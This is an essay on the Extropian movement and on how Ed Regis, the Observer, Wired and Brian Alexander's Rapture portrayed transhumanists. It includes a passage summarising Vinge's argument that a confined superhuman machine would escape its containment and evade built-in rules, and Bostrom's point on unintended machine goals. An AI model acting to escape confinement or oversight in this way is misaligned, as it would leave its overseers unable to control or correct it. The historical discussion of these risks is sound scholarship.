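# Brian Alexander's Rapture and early journalism on transhumanists and Extropians

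## Who were the Extropians, and what did they expect of intelligent machines?

Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* (1990), Brian Alexander's *Rapture* (2003) and Joel Garreau's *Radical Evolution* (2005) are reporters' books about people who hoped technology would free them from ageing, death and the other limits of the human body. Some of those people also expected machines far more intelligent than any human, at a time when few outsiders took the idea seriously. Comparing the books with one another and with press reports on the same circle shows how much of that expectation reached general readers and in what form.

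Transhumanism is the view that people should use science and technology to overcome the biological limits of human life, including ageing and death. The Extropians were a largely libertarian branch of transhumanists that formed in California in the late 1980s around Max More and Tom Morrow. More explains in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that humanists relied on education and culture to improve people, while transhumanists want to change human biology as well. The end point is the posthuman, a being so changed by technology that it no longer counts as human by present standards. In *Full text of my response to Erik Davis from Feedmag*, More (2000) replied to a critic who had called the Extropians "self-proclaimed posthumans", and insisted that nobody alive was posthuman.

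Most of the technologies the Extropians counted on did not exist. Life extension meant research or practice aimed at lengthening the maximum human lifespan. Anyone who died too soon could fall back on cryonics, the storage of a dead person's body or head at very low temperature in the hope of later revival. Revival would require repairing frozen tissue at a very fine scale, and Extropians hoped to do this with molecular nanotechnology, the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to build things with machines that place individual molecules. Uploading would copy the workings of a person's brain into a computer so that the mind could continue there without the body. To explain why the copy would be a continuation of the person, More appeals to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is a belief or a desire because of its causal role, not the material that carries it out. If synthetic parts gradually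 replaced a person's neurons and did the same work, More argues, the same mind and personality might persist.

### From a magazine to an institute

More, born Max O'Connor, studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. While there, he became the first person in Europe to sign up for cryonic storage with the American organisation Alcor, according to *The Extropian Creed* by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000). He moved to the University of Southern California for a doctorate and met Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow. In August or September 1988 the two published 50 copies of a magazine, *Extropy*, which covered life extension, machine intelligence, space exploration and uploading. Bell had coined the title as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down.

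An email list followed in 1991, and most of the movement's activity took place there. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, the sociologist James Hughes (2002) reports that the main list and its offshoots drew thousands of subscribers, and that most people who considered themselves Extropians had never met another in person.

Accounts of when the magazine became an organisation differ. Natasha Vita-More, the institute's last president, wrote in Extropy Institute's *Next Steps* (2006) that More and Bell formed it in 1990. Hughes puts the founding in 1992. Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes* says the institute lasted 17 years, which would mean it began in 1989. The institute's own date is the most credible, although Vita-More was writing sixteen years later. More said in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that the magazine "evolved into" the institute, which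 suggests that the accounts may differ because there was no single founding day.

The first Extro conference met in Sunnyvale, California, in 1994, and four more followed, the last in 2001. Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* lists the roboticist Hans Moravec as keynote speaker in 1994, on "The Age of Robots", and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1995. In 2006 the institute's board voted unanimously to close it. Vita-More gave the reason in a letter, writing that the mission was "essentially completed". A libertarian blogger reported the news in History News Network's *Extropy Institute closing doors* (2006) and put the word "victory" in quotation marks.

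### The Extropian Principles

More published the first version of the movement's creed in 1990 and kept revising it. The early 1990s text, reproduced by Hughes, had five principles: Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. Version 3.0, *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998), had seven. It opens with Perpetual Progress, the pursuit of more intelligence, an indefinite lifespan and the removal of political, cultural and biological limits. Self-Transformation applies the same ambition to the individual. Practical Optimism calls for acting on positive expectations instead of waiting for rescue, and Intelligent Technology calls for using science to overcome biological limits. The other three principles, Open Society, Self-Direction and Rational Thinking, support free speech, decentralised power, personal responsibility and a readiness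 to hear criticism.

Some of the new names were responses to complaints. "Boundless Expansion" had sounded to many people like growth for its own sake, a plan to "pave over the universe", as More (2000) put it in *Re: v2.5 vs v3.0*. "Spontaneous Order" had referred to the libertarian doctrine, taken from Friedrich Hayek and Ayn Rand, that markets create order without anyone in charge while the state stifles it. Hughes reads its replacement, "Open Society", as a retreat to a much milder libertarianism. The members' own politics mostly stayed the same. In a survey of the email list in February and March 2002, 56% of respondents described themselves as libertarian or as favouring anarchism or self-governance.

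More wrote that the Principles deliberately specify no particular beliefs or technologies, so Extropians did not have to accept any forecast about machines. Many nonetheless "are and long have been singularitarians", as More (2000) told the list in *Re: extropian enemies lists*. The term refers to an argument that most of them knew from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

### The argument for the Singularity

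*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), first presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, builds on a passage the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

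Good's steps don't specify how long each round of improvement takes. Vinge argued by analogy that progress would be fast. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests changes only in the real world. Humans can simulate outcomes in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations even faster would be about as far ahead of us as we are of animals, and changes that people had expected in a million years might happen in the next century. Vinge called this event the Singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us.

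Superintelligence, an intelligence far beyond the best human minds, might arrive in any of four ways, in Vinge's account:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

The first three depend on hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Based on that trend, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. To avoid the vagueness of earlier AI enthusiasts, he added that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

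The predicted dates are weaker than the argument for an intelligence explosion, because a trend in hardware does not show that anyone will know what to run on it. Vinge acknowledged that creating the software would probably be "a tricky process" with many false starts, so self-aware machines would have to wait for hardware well beyond the brain's. The brain's power was also uncertain. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match it in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons do much more computing than generally believed. If so, the machines of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If the predictions failed, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, leaving powerful computers everywhere but none that ever became self-aware.

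Vinge held that if the Singularity could happen, it would. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbade the work would only ensure that someone else got there first. Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their results safely. Vinge replied by comparing such a machine to a person locked in a house, with limited data access to the outside and masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely find a way out. Even this machine would have only "weak superhumanity", a human-grade mind at high speed. Vinge thought a strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours as ours differs from a dog's, and a dog could not reach a human insight just by thinking faster. He thought building rules into the machine would also fail, because any rules strict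 enough to work would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

Vinge wrote that the outcome could be "pretty bad", with human extinction one possibility and perhaps not the most frightening. Vinge pointed to how people treat animals, and imagined minds equal to ours used as components of larger systems. Some of these minds would be so single-minded that a person like that would be considered ill. Vinge had hoped that enhancing humans would be safer than building AI, but became unsure. Enhanced people would form "a rather sinister elite" and keep the aggression that humans evolved, while an AI designed without that history might be kinder.

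Extropians questioned these ideas among themselves. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and a two-week open debate followed on the Extropians' email list in September 1998. Hanson objected mainly to the timing. Most people would grant that intelligence might transform itself and its world over a billion years, but Vinge had compressed that into a few years. Hanson wrote in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* that allowing for a slow change as well "does not substitute for an analysis" in favour of a fast one. Max More also disputed the timing. In his reply, which Hanson (1998) forwarded as *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge reduced his case to two claims. He argued that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another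 few years, and that the progress it produced would be harder for us to understand than any before. He treated a sudden takeoff as a plausible side effect rather than a third claim, and argued for it mostly by analogy with the past, so Hanson's objection stood.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom disputed the claim that the world after the Singularity is unpredictable. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, which Hanson collected, he argued that if nothing can be known about that world, nobody has a reason to try to make it go well. Bostrom thought a good deal could be known, because a superintelligence would act on whatever values its makers gave it. Intelligence alone would not make it rebel, but its makers might give it unintended values through a serious mistake. He found it perfectly conceivable that a superintelligence's sole purpose could be to turn the matter of the universe into park benches.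 Vinge's story of the locked house assumes that the captive wants to get out, and Bostrom's argument explains where such a desire could come from.

### Benefits and dangers

So the members of the email list had a detailed account of the danger by 1998, but the Principles of the same year barely reflect it. In that document, More includes artificial intelligence in a long list of technologies that would speed up a transformation of "our lives for the better", and writes that profound innovation "excites rather than frightens us". He favours "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but in the same sentence he promises that Extropians will not "cringe before the unfamiliar".

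Some in the movement expected machines to replace humanity and did not consider this a danger. Moravec told the writer Mark Dery in 1993 that people were "going to be left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel, who quotes the exchange, thinks Moravec was playing devil's advocate, and contrasts the remark with More's picture of a benevolent superior being. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young member of the list, wanted to bring about the Singularity. Goertzel describes his plan for "seed AI" as an attempt to engineer the explosion Good had described, by writing a modest program that could alter its own code to become ever smarter and then work out nanotechnology and the rest for us. Yet when Yudkowsky complained on the list that technology always finds military uses and keeps lowering the cost of wiping out human life, More replied, in *Dynamic optimism*, that the principle of optimism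 never implied a future without dangers.

In 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published an essay urging humanity to give up genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Replying for Extropy Institute, More argued that six billion people would never agree to do so. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are comparatively easy to detect, and More thought a partial ban would disarm responsible people and leave the technologies to everyone else. Giving them up would also prolong the "serial extinction" of human beings, one at a time, through ageing and disease. More conceded that the dangers of superintelligence had "received less attention than those of nanotechnology", perhaps because AI seemed to get further away with every step towards it, and said people should put more thought into ways of limiting superintelligence. More preferred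 that humans absorb machine intelligence into themselves as it developed, so that no rival species would arise.

More and Vinge agreed that competition makes a ban hopeless. More took this as a reason to hurry, though it gave Vinge cause for dread. The merger More recommended is the same human enhancement that Vinge had examined and could not call safe.

That July, in the reply to Erik Davis, More conceded that "until recently, we have emphasized the positive possibilities more than the potential dangers", but added that there had been no shortage of doomsayers to emphasize the dangers. More (2001) repeated the admission in *Re: more on Brand and the Singularity idea*, while denying that Extropian optimism had ever been boundless. The conference programmes also show this change in emphasis. No title from 1994 concerns the risks of AI. A panel in 1997 debated whether AI would arrive gradually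 or suddenly, and in 2001 Yudkowsky and three others discussed "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence". But the institute also presented the 2001 meeting as part of a "cultural counter-offensive" against the opponents of technology. A later prologue to the creed, in Extropy Institute's *Principles of Extropy*, refers to "opportunities, challenges, and dangers".

Everyday discussion on the list seems to have changed less. Hughes found in 2002 that members generally dismissed talk of catastrophe, either as easy to remedy or as an acceptable risk given the rewards. The average respondent to that year's poll expected the next breakthrough or shakeup that would "radically reshape the future of humanity" to come in 2017, and only 21% expected no such event.

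Max More was more cautious than they were. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, More distinguished three meanings of "Singularity": a horizon beyond which prediction fails, a runaway of superintelligent AI in which humans have no guaranteed place, and a fast but continuous "surge" into a posthuman era. He expected the surge, not before 2020 and probably around the middle of the century, but granted that a single runaway AI was "entirely possible". He dwelt more on his worry about believers. He thought Vinge's language came "dangerously close to encouraging a belief in a Future Rapture", and he already knew of too many advocates of long life who neither exercised nor ate well because they trusted medicine to cure ageing before they died.

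## How did Ed Regis and the press portray the movement?

When *Great Mambo Chicken* came out in 1990, the Extropians had little more than a two-year-old magazine. Regis wrote about an older and looser network of rocket builders, cryonicists, space enthusiasts and roboticists, from whom the Extropians took many of their ideas. Regis, who had taught philosophy at Howard University, came to them as a sceptic. At a conference at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where he gave a paper on whether a 400-year voyage to another star could be moral, he heard Dave Criswell propose taking the Sun apart. He was "livid" that taxpayers supported such work, but the more he read of Criswell's paper, the more plausible he found it.

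Regis told this story in an interview with *Cryonics*, the magazine of the cryonics organisation Alcor, in November 1990. Henson (1992), in *Cryonics background material available*, reposted the interview to an online newsgroup along with two reviews from the same issue. Regis said he had looked for people with the most far-out ideas that broke no known law of nature. He defined a crackpot as someone whose proposal did break one, such as the inventor of a perpetual motion machine.

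An idea can pass that test even if no one knows how to carry it out. Regis thought everything in the book except time travel was possible, but he did not expect these things soon. Drexler's circle had a slogan that molecular nanotechnology would take thirty years with luck and ten without. The earlier date was the unlucky one, presumably because people would have less time to prepare, though Regis did not comment on this. He found both figures "wildly optimistic" and did not expect such things within fifty years.

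### The people in the book

Drexler appears in the book with Ralph Merkle, who worked on nanotechnology and cryonics, and Robert Ettinger, the founder of cryonics. The book also covers the ideas about uploading of Moravec, who ran a robotics laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. Bob Truax, who had built the steam-powered rocket in which the stuntman Evel Knievel tried to jump the Snake River Canyon, wanted to put a person into space privately. Keith Henson connects many of the others. He lectured on nanotechnology, took part in Alcor's legal battles and co-founded the L5 Society, which promoted space colonies.

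Cryonics was not in Regis's original proposal. On 7 January 1988 he was interviewing Truax, who blurted out that he would like to have his head frozen one day. The same day, the authorities took Alcor's Mike Darwin in for questioning. An Alcor team had removed the head of Dora Kent, the mother of the cryonicist Saul Kent, to freeze it, and the Riverside County coroner wanted to autopsy her brain. Moravec supported Alcor in the court case with a legal declaration that drew on his theoretical work on uploading minds, although nobody could actually upload one. Alcor blocked the autopsy.

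The chickens in the book's title came from a real experiment. A passage that appears to be from the book, copied into the blog post *The Great Mambo Chicken*, describes how Milt Smith of the University of California at Davis studied the effects of strong gravity in the 1970s. Smith chose chickens because they walk upright on two legs, as people do. He kept hundreds of them in two eighteen-foot centrifuges at two and a half times normal gravity, for three to six months or longer. Unlike most of the people in the book, Smith had measurements to support his idea. Over twenty-three generations the birds lost excess fat, grew bigger muscles and tripled their capacity for work, as measured by treadmill tests and wingbeating exercises.

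Regis called the spirit of all this "fin-de-siècle hubristic mania", an end-of-century craze of overreaching pride. Steve Bridge, one of the *Cryonics* reviewers, took the phrase as "a sort of compliment" and noticed that Regis let his subjects suggest that the pride might be justified. Regis did not want most of what his subjects offered. He favoured life extension "to some degree", but did not want to become a computer program or live in a "bush robot", one of the mechanical bodies proposed in the book for human minds.

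### Moravec's uploading procedure

Moravec described uploading in his book *Mind Children* (1988) and more briefly in *After Life* (1989). He estimated how much computing a brain does, starting with the retina. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to produce one of them, which makes a billion instructions per second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so Moravec multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise and got 10 trillion instructions per second. The price of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty.

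Multiplying by 1,000 or 100,000 instead of the compromise figure would move the dates by only about seven years. The estimate depends far more on whether the rest of the brain works like the retina and whether a program that finds edges and motion does everything retinal cells do.

Moravec wanted uploading because he expected machines to overtake people. Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, called this an "annoying certainty" and offered uploading as the solution. Long life would lose much of its point, he wrote three years later, if people spent it listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. He considered two alternatives. Genetic engineering would still leave people with neurons, which switch less than a thousand times a second, so an engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot". Moving a living brain into a robot body would leave its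 intelligence as limited as before. The mind therefore had to leave the brain, and Moravec imagined the operation as follows:

1. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a fully conscious patient and lays a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and record the pulses passing among the neurons.
2. The surgeon uses these measurements, and a thorough knowledge of how brains are built, to write a program that simulates the top layer. A computer runs the program on the same inputs that the living tissue receives, and the surgeon adjusts it until the outputs match almost perfectly.
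3. The patient receives a button. Pressing it makes electrodes override the living tissue and pass the simulation's output to the rest of the brain. The patient should feel no difference.
4. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts away the tissue, which no longer affects anything, and goes down to the next layer.
5. When the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts out the hand and the body dies. After a moment of quiet and darkness the patient's eyes open in a new body, which the simulation now controls.

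The button is meant to reassure the patient, but it cannot show whether the patient survives. Signals in the brain cause the patient to say "I feel no different", and an accurate simulation reproduces those signals. The patient would therefore say the same words whether or not the experience had changed. The button tests the accuracy of the copy, and Moravec still needs functionalism, the theory More relied on, to conclude that the copy is the same person.

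Moravec's account of life afterwards makes the conclusion harder to maintain. The program could run on two machines at once, giving two "thinking, feeling versions of you". Copies could merge their memories with each other's and with other people's, until "in the long run you will remember mostly other people's experiences". Moravec accepted that identity would lose its present meaning. But he had begun by asking how particular living people could take part in the future, and in his account little of any of them would remain by the end.

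### Superintelligence in Regis's book

Regis also reported that Moravec thought a powerful enough computer could bring back the dead. In a passage from the book that The New Atlantis, a journal critical of transhumanism, quotes, Moravec hopes to bring back Isaac Newton using a copy of the *Principia* and whatever "flimsy disturbances" Newton's speech had left in the air. Regis asks why "the superintelligences of the future" shouldn't go much further than archaeologists, who reconstruct whole cultures from pottery shards.

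The critic checked Regis's mention of old sound waves against *Mind Children* and did not find it in the relevant section. Moravec had suggested genetic code, film, handwriting, medical records and the memories of associates. The *Cryonics* reviewers had praised Regis's accuracy, but he seems to have embellished his source here, although the critic allowed that the phrase was probably figurative. The critic objected mainly to Moravec's idea, arguing that such records capture only the outward details of a life, so a simulated Newton would be closer to a caricature than to the real person.

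Regis was already writing about superintelligence in 1990. In this passage it is a research assistant that is very good at recovering dead people, and the passage does not mention Good's chain of machines designing better machines. The book appeared three years before Vinge's essay, and neither the passages that The New Atlantis quotes nor the early reviews mention the Singularity.

Regis often states his subject's argument as a question in his own voice, as he does with the superintelligences, so the reader can't tell how far he agrees. He does it again with the computer scientist Dave Jefferson, who held that a population of simulated rabbits was alive because it grew, adapted, reproduced and evolved. If programs could replicate, mutate and learn, Regis asks, "why couldn't they be considered in some sense alive?" Some twenty years after the book appeared, The New Atlantis found him "broadly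 sympathetic", with only a few scattered pages of serious criticism.

### How reviewers took it

Most reviewers enjoyed the book for its characters. Publishers Weekly's review, *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, called the book "hilarious but nevertheless sympathetic". Rheingold's review, *Great Mambo Chicken & The Transhuman Condition*, compared Regis to an anthropologist on an expedition among Americans who talk routinely about galactic engineering, and found him "never condescending". Darwin and Ralph Whelan, reviewing for *Cryonics*, wrote that Regis in effect agrees that these people look nuts, then asks "what if they're not?" They were delighted with the book, but Alcor was one of its subjects and Darwin was one of its characters. Bridge openly hoped it would bring in "like-minded individuals".

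The libertarian magazine Reason was less sympathetic. In its *Weird Science* (1991), Charles Oliver compared the visionaries to medieval theologians counting angels on a pin. He complained that they talked at length about what tiny robots could do but hardly at all about how to make them. This was a fair objection to much of the programme, and Regis's test for crackpots did not address it.

Oliver also described a box in which Drexler's machines would turn grass clippings into beef. He joked that without safeguards they would go on until the universe was "a giant rump roast". Seven years later, Bostrom seriously presented almost the same scenario, with a superintelligence and park benches. Oliver's robots have little or no intelligence, and he did not pursue the idea. He concluded that Regis's subjects were at worst "harmless eccentrics", because none of them wanted the government to impose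 their plans. That addresses a libertarian's worry about coercion, but not the risk of an accident or of a race between competitors of the kind Vinge feared, since either could happen without the state.

Wendy Grossman reviewed Regis's book for *New Scientist* in 1992 and returned to it in 2025 in net.wars' *More Everything Forever*, a review of Adam Becker's book on Silicon Valley's plans for humanity. Grossman recalled that in 1992 it was tempting to blame the craziness on the approaching millennium, and Regis could present his subjects as "a mostly whacked-out bunch of dreamers". Their successors, Grossman wrote, have the same dreams along with "massive amounts of money and power". If Grossman is right, Oliver's reassurance no longer holds, because private wealth can do what he thought only a government could. Grossman's summary of Regis's book mentions cryonics, rockets, centrifuges and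 brain backups, but not the "AI Overlords" that come first in the subtitle of Becker's.

### Wired and the Observer

Regis met the Extropians as a group at their first conference in 1994, where Moravec's keynote argued that robots would inevitably supersede humans. His profile of them, "Meet the Extropians", ran in the technology magazine *Wired* that October. According to The New Republic's *Only Human*, it presented a philosophy of transcendence whose followers would acquire "drastically augmented intellects, memories, and physical powers". Hughes credits the profile with greatly increasing the group's visibility, and he uses it as his source for More's explanation that his new name was a reminder "always to improve, never to be static".

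Regis also described the Extropian handshake. In 2001 Tom Bell told the email list that Regis had the mechanics "largely right", but had left out a member's warning to keep the thumb on the outside. Max More agreed and said he still did the handshake. Bell cheerfully admitted that it was very silly, and recalled that some early members had wanted to add a principle called "Earn Fun". Outsiders reported some things as absurd that the Extropians already meant as jokes.

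*The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story in the British newspaper the *Observer*, is the longest of these press reports and also describes the handshake. McClellan visited More and his friends in Los Angeles and found a small movement, with about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people following the mailing list. Its institute was an office upstairs in More's apartment. The article uses a dozen or so details of dress, vocabulary and changed names to make the group seem comic before it presents any of their arguments. Members called death "de-animation" and gloomy news "disasturbation". One of them, Jay Prime Positive, demonstrated the handshake in a room with a ceiling too low for its final leap towards the stars.

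The story opens with uploading. Jay expected to spend most of his time in "dataspace" but wanted several bodies for visits to the physical world, at least one of them female. McClellan asked More whether these ideas came from hatred of the body. More said he liked his body very much, and that people would want new bodies with their brains "replaced with something more effective". That is close to Moravec's reason for uploading, but McClellan did not ask what the more effective brains were for, or what else besides people might have one. He presented uploading as a way to avoid death and try out new selves.

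More wanted to protect the environment by privatising the air and the oceans. He argued that anybody could currently pollute them without paying, while private owners would have a reason to look after them. Extropians expected to live long enough to be affected themselves: "It's not our children and grandchildren we're worried about. It's ourselves." The pollution argument is ordinary economics, but it depends on someone being able to own part of a moving atmosphere and charge for its use, and neither More nor McClellan explained how. McClellan presented the proposal as a typical Extropian idea without challenging it.

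He was more patient with More's general defence. "Our ideas don't require any new physics to work," More told him, adding that Extropians simply followed a chain of thought further than other people would. This defence relies on Regis's test for crackpots and has the same weakness. McClellan admitted that More argued so calmly that "you find yourself being drawn in".

Near the end of his story, McClellan considers dismissing the Extropians as "techno-nuts" but decides against it because, he writes, scientists in respectable American research laboratories could be heard "batting around the same ideas". He names no laboratory or scientist, though he could have named Moravec or Minsky. He spends only one sentence on this claim, which is the most important in the story because it would make the movement a sign of a wider trend.

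McClellan never mentions the Singularity, artificial intelligence or superintelligence, although Vinge's essay was two years old by then. He comes closest when he briefly mentions Robin Hanson's writing on what would happen if uploading became real, which he turns into a joke about Extropians never looking down. The omission may not be entirely his doing, because the meeting he attended was about raising money and the members he quotes talked about cryonics, lifestyle and bodies.

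### Later coverage and the quarrel with Erik Davis

The *Observer* had introduced the Extropians to its readers as a "Californian cult", and others kept using the word. In June 1997 a subscriber to the Extropians' list posted the entry about them from the reference guide *alt.culture*, which called them a "mini-cult of fewer than 500 members". The entry uses much of McClellan's material, including the privatised air and the special vocabulary, and says that *Wired* had "hymned" the group's "slender achievements". Another subscriber had already defended the word "cult" as pretty accurate, if it meant a small group of like-minded people.

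Other critics took the ideas more seriously but were more hostile to them. Hughes recounts that the *Wired* contributor Paulina Borsook debated More on the magazine's website in 1996 and accused him of selfishness, elitism and escapism. In his book *Escape Velocity*, Mark Dery accused the Extropians of "body-loathing". These criticisms were about character and politics, and did not depend on whether machines would ever become intelligent.

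Moravec brought some reporters closer to the subject. Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* told readers in the early 1990s that Moravec foresaw four generations of robots and then "the eventual retirement of humanity", and that forecasting becomes difficult where greater intelligences are concerned, a point much like Vinge's. The Associated Press story *Researchers Push Limits of Humanity* (1998) left that point out. It is mostly about students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wore their computers, and it introduces Moravec as a man who expected people to be downloading their minds into robot bodies within fifty years. He promised that they would be more intelligent and would not die. The philosopher Don Ihde replied that this was a "refusal to accept finitude", and doubted that anyone would have a healthy arm amputated to get a stronger artificial one.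 The reporter worried about dangers that came from other people, both for those who could not afford to be "upgraded" and from gangs harvesting organs in the slums.

In 2000, More argued with the writer Erik Davis about the self. Davis had begun a column in the online magazine *Feed* on "the posthuman condition". More wrote a reply, which *Feed* held for four months and then mostly cut, so he posted the full text to the Extropians' list. Davis's side appears there only in the phrases More chose to quote.

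Davis thought that science had come no closer to answering the question "Who am I?", and that a "necessary and nearly irreducible gap" separates consciousness as we feel it from consciousness as science describes it. More mocked the wording, asking whether the gap was necessary or merely hard to reduce, and replied that functionalists see no such gap and that neuroscience was steadily replacing ignorance with knowledge. But learning more about how the brain works does not by itself show that a copy of its workings would be you. If Davis was right about the gap, Moravec's patient could die during the operation despite passing every test.

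Davis had also written of the Extropians' "almost adolescent hatred of limitations". More replied that they hated racism and central control too, and asked whether this was an "almost adolescent hatred of Nazism". The comparison works only if human limits are plainly evil, which was the point in dispute. He had a stronger answer to the charge that Extropians expected a "utopian transhuman paradise". He wrote that they expected conflict and struggle to continue, and wanted a society that kept improving instead of a finished one. He agreed with Davis that changing human nature would have psychological and cultural consequences that people ought to think through. His reply mentions artificial intelligence once, in a list of sciences that were helping people understand themselves.

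## What did Rapture report, and why did it centre on biology?

Brian Alexander reported on biotechnology before he wrote about the Extropians. He was a contributing editor at *Wired*, which had run Regis's profile of the group in 1994. He had earlier written a book about rainforests, and the reference entry *Alexander, Brian 1959- (Brian Robert Alexander)* quotes reviewers who thought it made rainforests seem less romantic. In *Do You Believe in Science?*, a review of *Rapture*, the transhumanist columnist Dvorsky (2004) recalls that Alexander's *Wired* cover story on human cloning prompted congressional investigations and a contest among would-be cloners.

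For the January 2000 issue of *Wired*, Alexander wrote "Don't Die, Stay Pretty", an article on ageing research built around Extro 4, the Extropians' 1999 conference in Berkeley. The Extropians were pleased with it. Burch (1999), Extropy Institute's vice president, told the email list in *MEDIA* that the magazine had "gone over the top" in promoting their view of the future. He reported that the article opened with Robert Bradbury, a fellow Extropian, questioning the panelists in a manner Burch called "energetic". Vita-More (1999), in another post headed *MEDIA*, was delighted that a full-page picture of her face appeared opposite one of Jeanne Calment, the Frenchwoman who lived to 122. The article featured Vita-More and Max More alongside the geneticist Cynthia Kenyon, the cell biologist Judith Campisi and William Haseltine, who ran the company Human Genome Sciences. In a passage that Vita-More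 copied out, Alexander imagines stem cells growing into shapes "never seen on any creature before", so that people could treat the body as a canvas.

Another subscriber, John Novak, was more critical. A chart beside the article gave people who would be 40 in 2000 a lifespan of 135 years, and people who would be 30 only 130. The two groups would therefore die in about 2095 and 2100, yet the article said there would be no effective limit on human life by 2099. Novak thought the text, which covered gene therapy, stem cells, artificial organs and telomeres (the protective ends of chromosomes), was much better than the chart. He still found the forecasts pessimistic because they seemed to consider only conventional medicine and genetics, and he expected more from medical nanotechnology by 2050. He had bought the magazine partly for a piece by Vinge, who wrote the Singularity essay. That piece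 was separate from the issue's report on the Extropians.

The theme of the conference partly explains the emphasis on biology. According to Extropy Institute's *TRANSHUMANIST FAQ*, Extro 4 was about "Challenges of Life Extension and Genetic Engineering". The 2001 meeting had a much wider theme, "Shaping Things to Come", and included a panel on friendly superintelligence. A reporter who based an article on that meeting would have gathered different material.

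### Scientists and enthusiasts

*Rapture* (2003) is about two groups that had long kept apart but were converging. Alexander begins the scientists' side of the story with the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane, whom he calls "The Prophet". In a 1923 speech, *Daedalus*, Haldane predicted in vitro fertilisation, gene therapy and hormone therapy. Alexander also admires him because he "gave biology power" and challenged young biologists to throw off old assumptions. Few of them did so in public. As Dvorsky retells it, scientists spent decades avoiding subjects such as human genetic engineering and "negligible senescence" (ageing too slow to measure), some because they feared for their funding and reputations.

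Meanwhile, people outside the laboratories worked out what to do with the biology once it was available. Dvorsky calls them "cultural facilitators" and names four: cryonics founder Robert Ettinger, futurist FM-2030, Max More and Natasha Vita-More. FM-2030, born F. M. Esfandiary, had taught "New Concepts of the Human" at the New School for Social Research in New York in the 1960s. By the early 1980s he was lecturing at the University of California, Los Angeles. According to Extropy Institute, he and Vita-More began holding gatherings there for people who called themselves transhumans. Vita-More had written a manifesto for transhumanist art in 1982, and from 1985 she presented a cable television programme on the subject. Hardly any biologists took part in these activities.

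In Dvorsky's summary, the mapping of the human genome and a better understanding of ageing brought the groups together. The bioethicist Carl Elliott, who reviewed *Rapture* for The American Prospect, describes the same change from outside the movement. He writes that until very recently many mainstream biologists thought of ageing research as a backwater full of fringe scientists and snake-oil salesmen, but that it had since become a showpiece. The Extropians had also recruited scientists. Around 2003 their institute's advisers included Roy Walford, who studied ageing, and Gregory Stock, who wrote about genetic engineering. Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil were also advisers, so the Extropians had drawn closer to other sciences as well as biology.

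The publisher's description of the hardcover, on Goodreads, went further than this evidence does, promising to show "how little separates the science elite from the dreamers". Ian Wilmut, who led the team that cloned Dolly the sheep, reviewed the book for Times Higher Education in *Stars and prizes of the regeneration game* (2004). He strongly supported research to treat disease and so extend healthy life modestly, but he found the quest for immortality, which Alexander presents as the common objective, "plain silly". Yet Wilmut's cloning technique was one of the enthusiasts' main reasons for hope. Scientists and enthusiasts could therefore be interested in the same technology and attend the same conferences with different aims, and a reporter who sees them together may think they are closer than they are.

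### Haseltine, West and the business of long life

The book centres on Haseltine, a former Harvard professor whom admirers called the father of regenerative medicine, the attempt to repair or regrow tissue that age or disease has damaged. Life extensionists regarded him as a hero. Wilmut thought Alexander also paid special attention to two other company founders: Craig Venter, whose Celera Genomics sequenced the human genome, and Michael West, who started Geron. Wilmut thought the book's main figures were American because the United States encouraged its scientists to exploit their discoveries commercially, while the British were "rather embarrassed" by the idea of a rich researcher.

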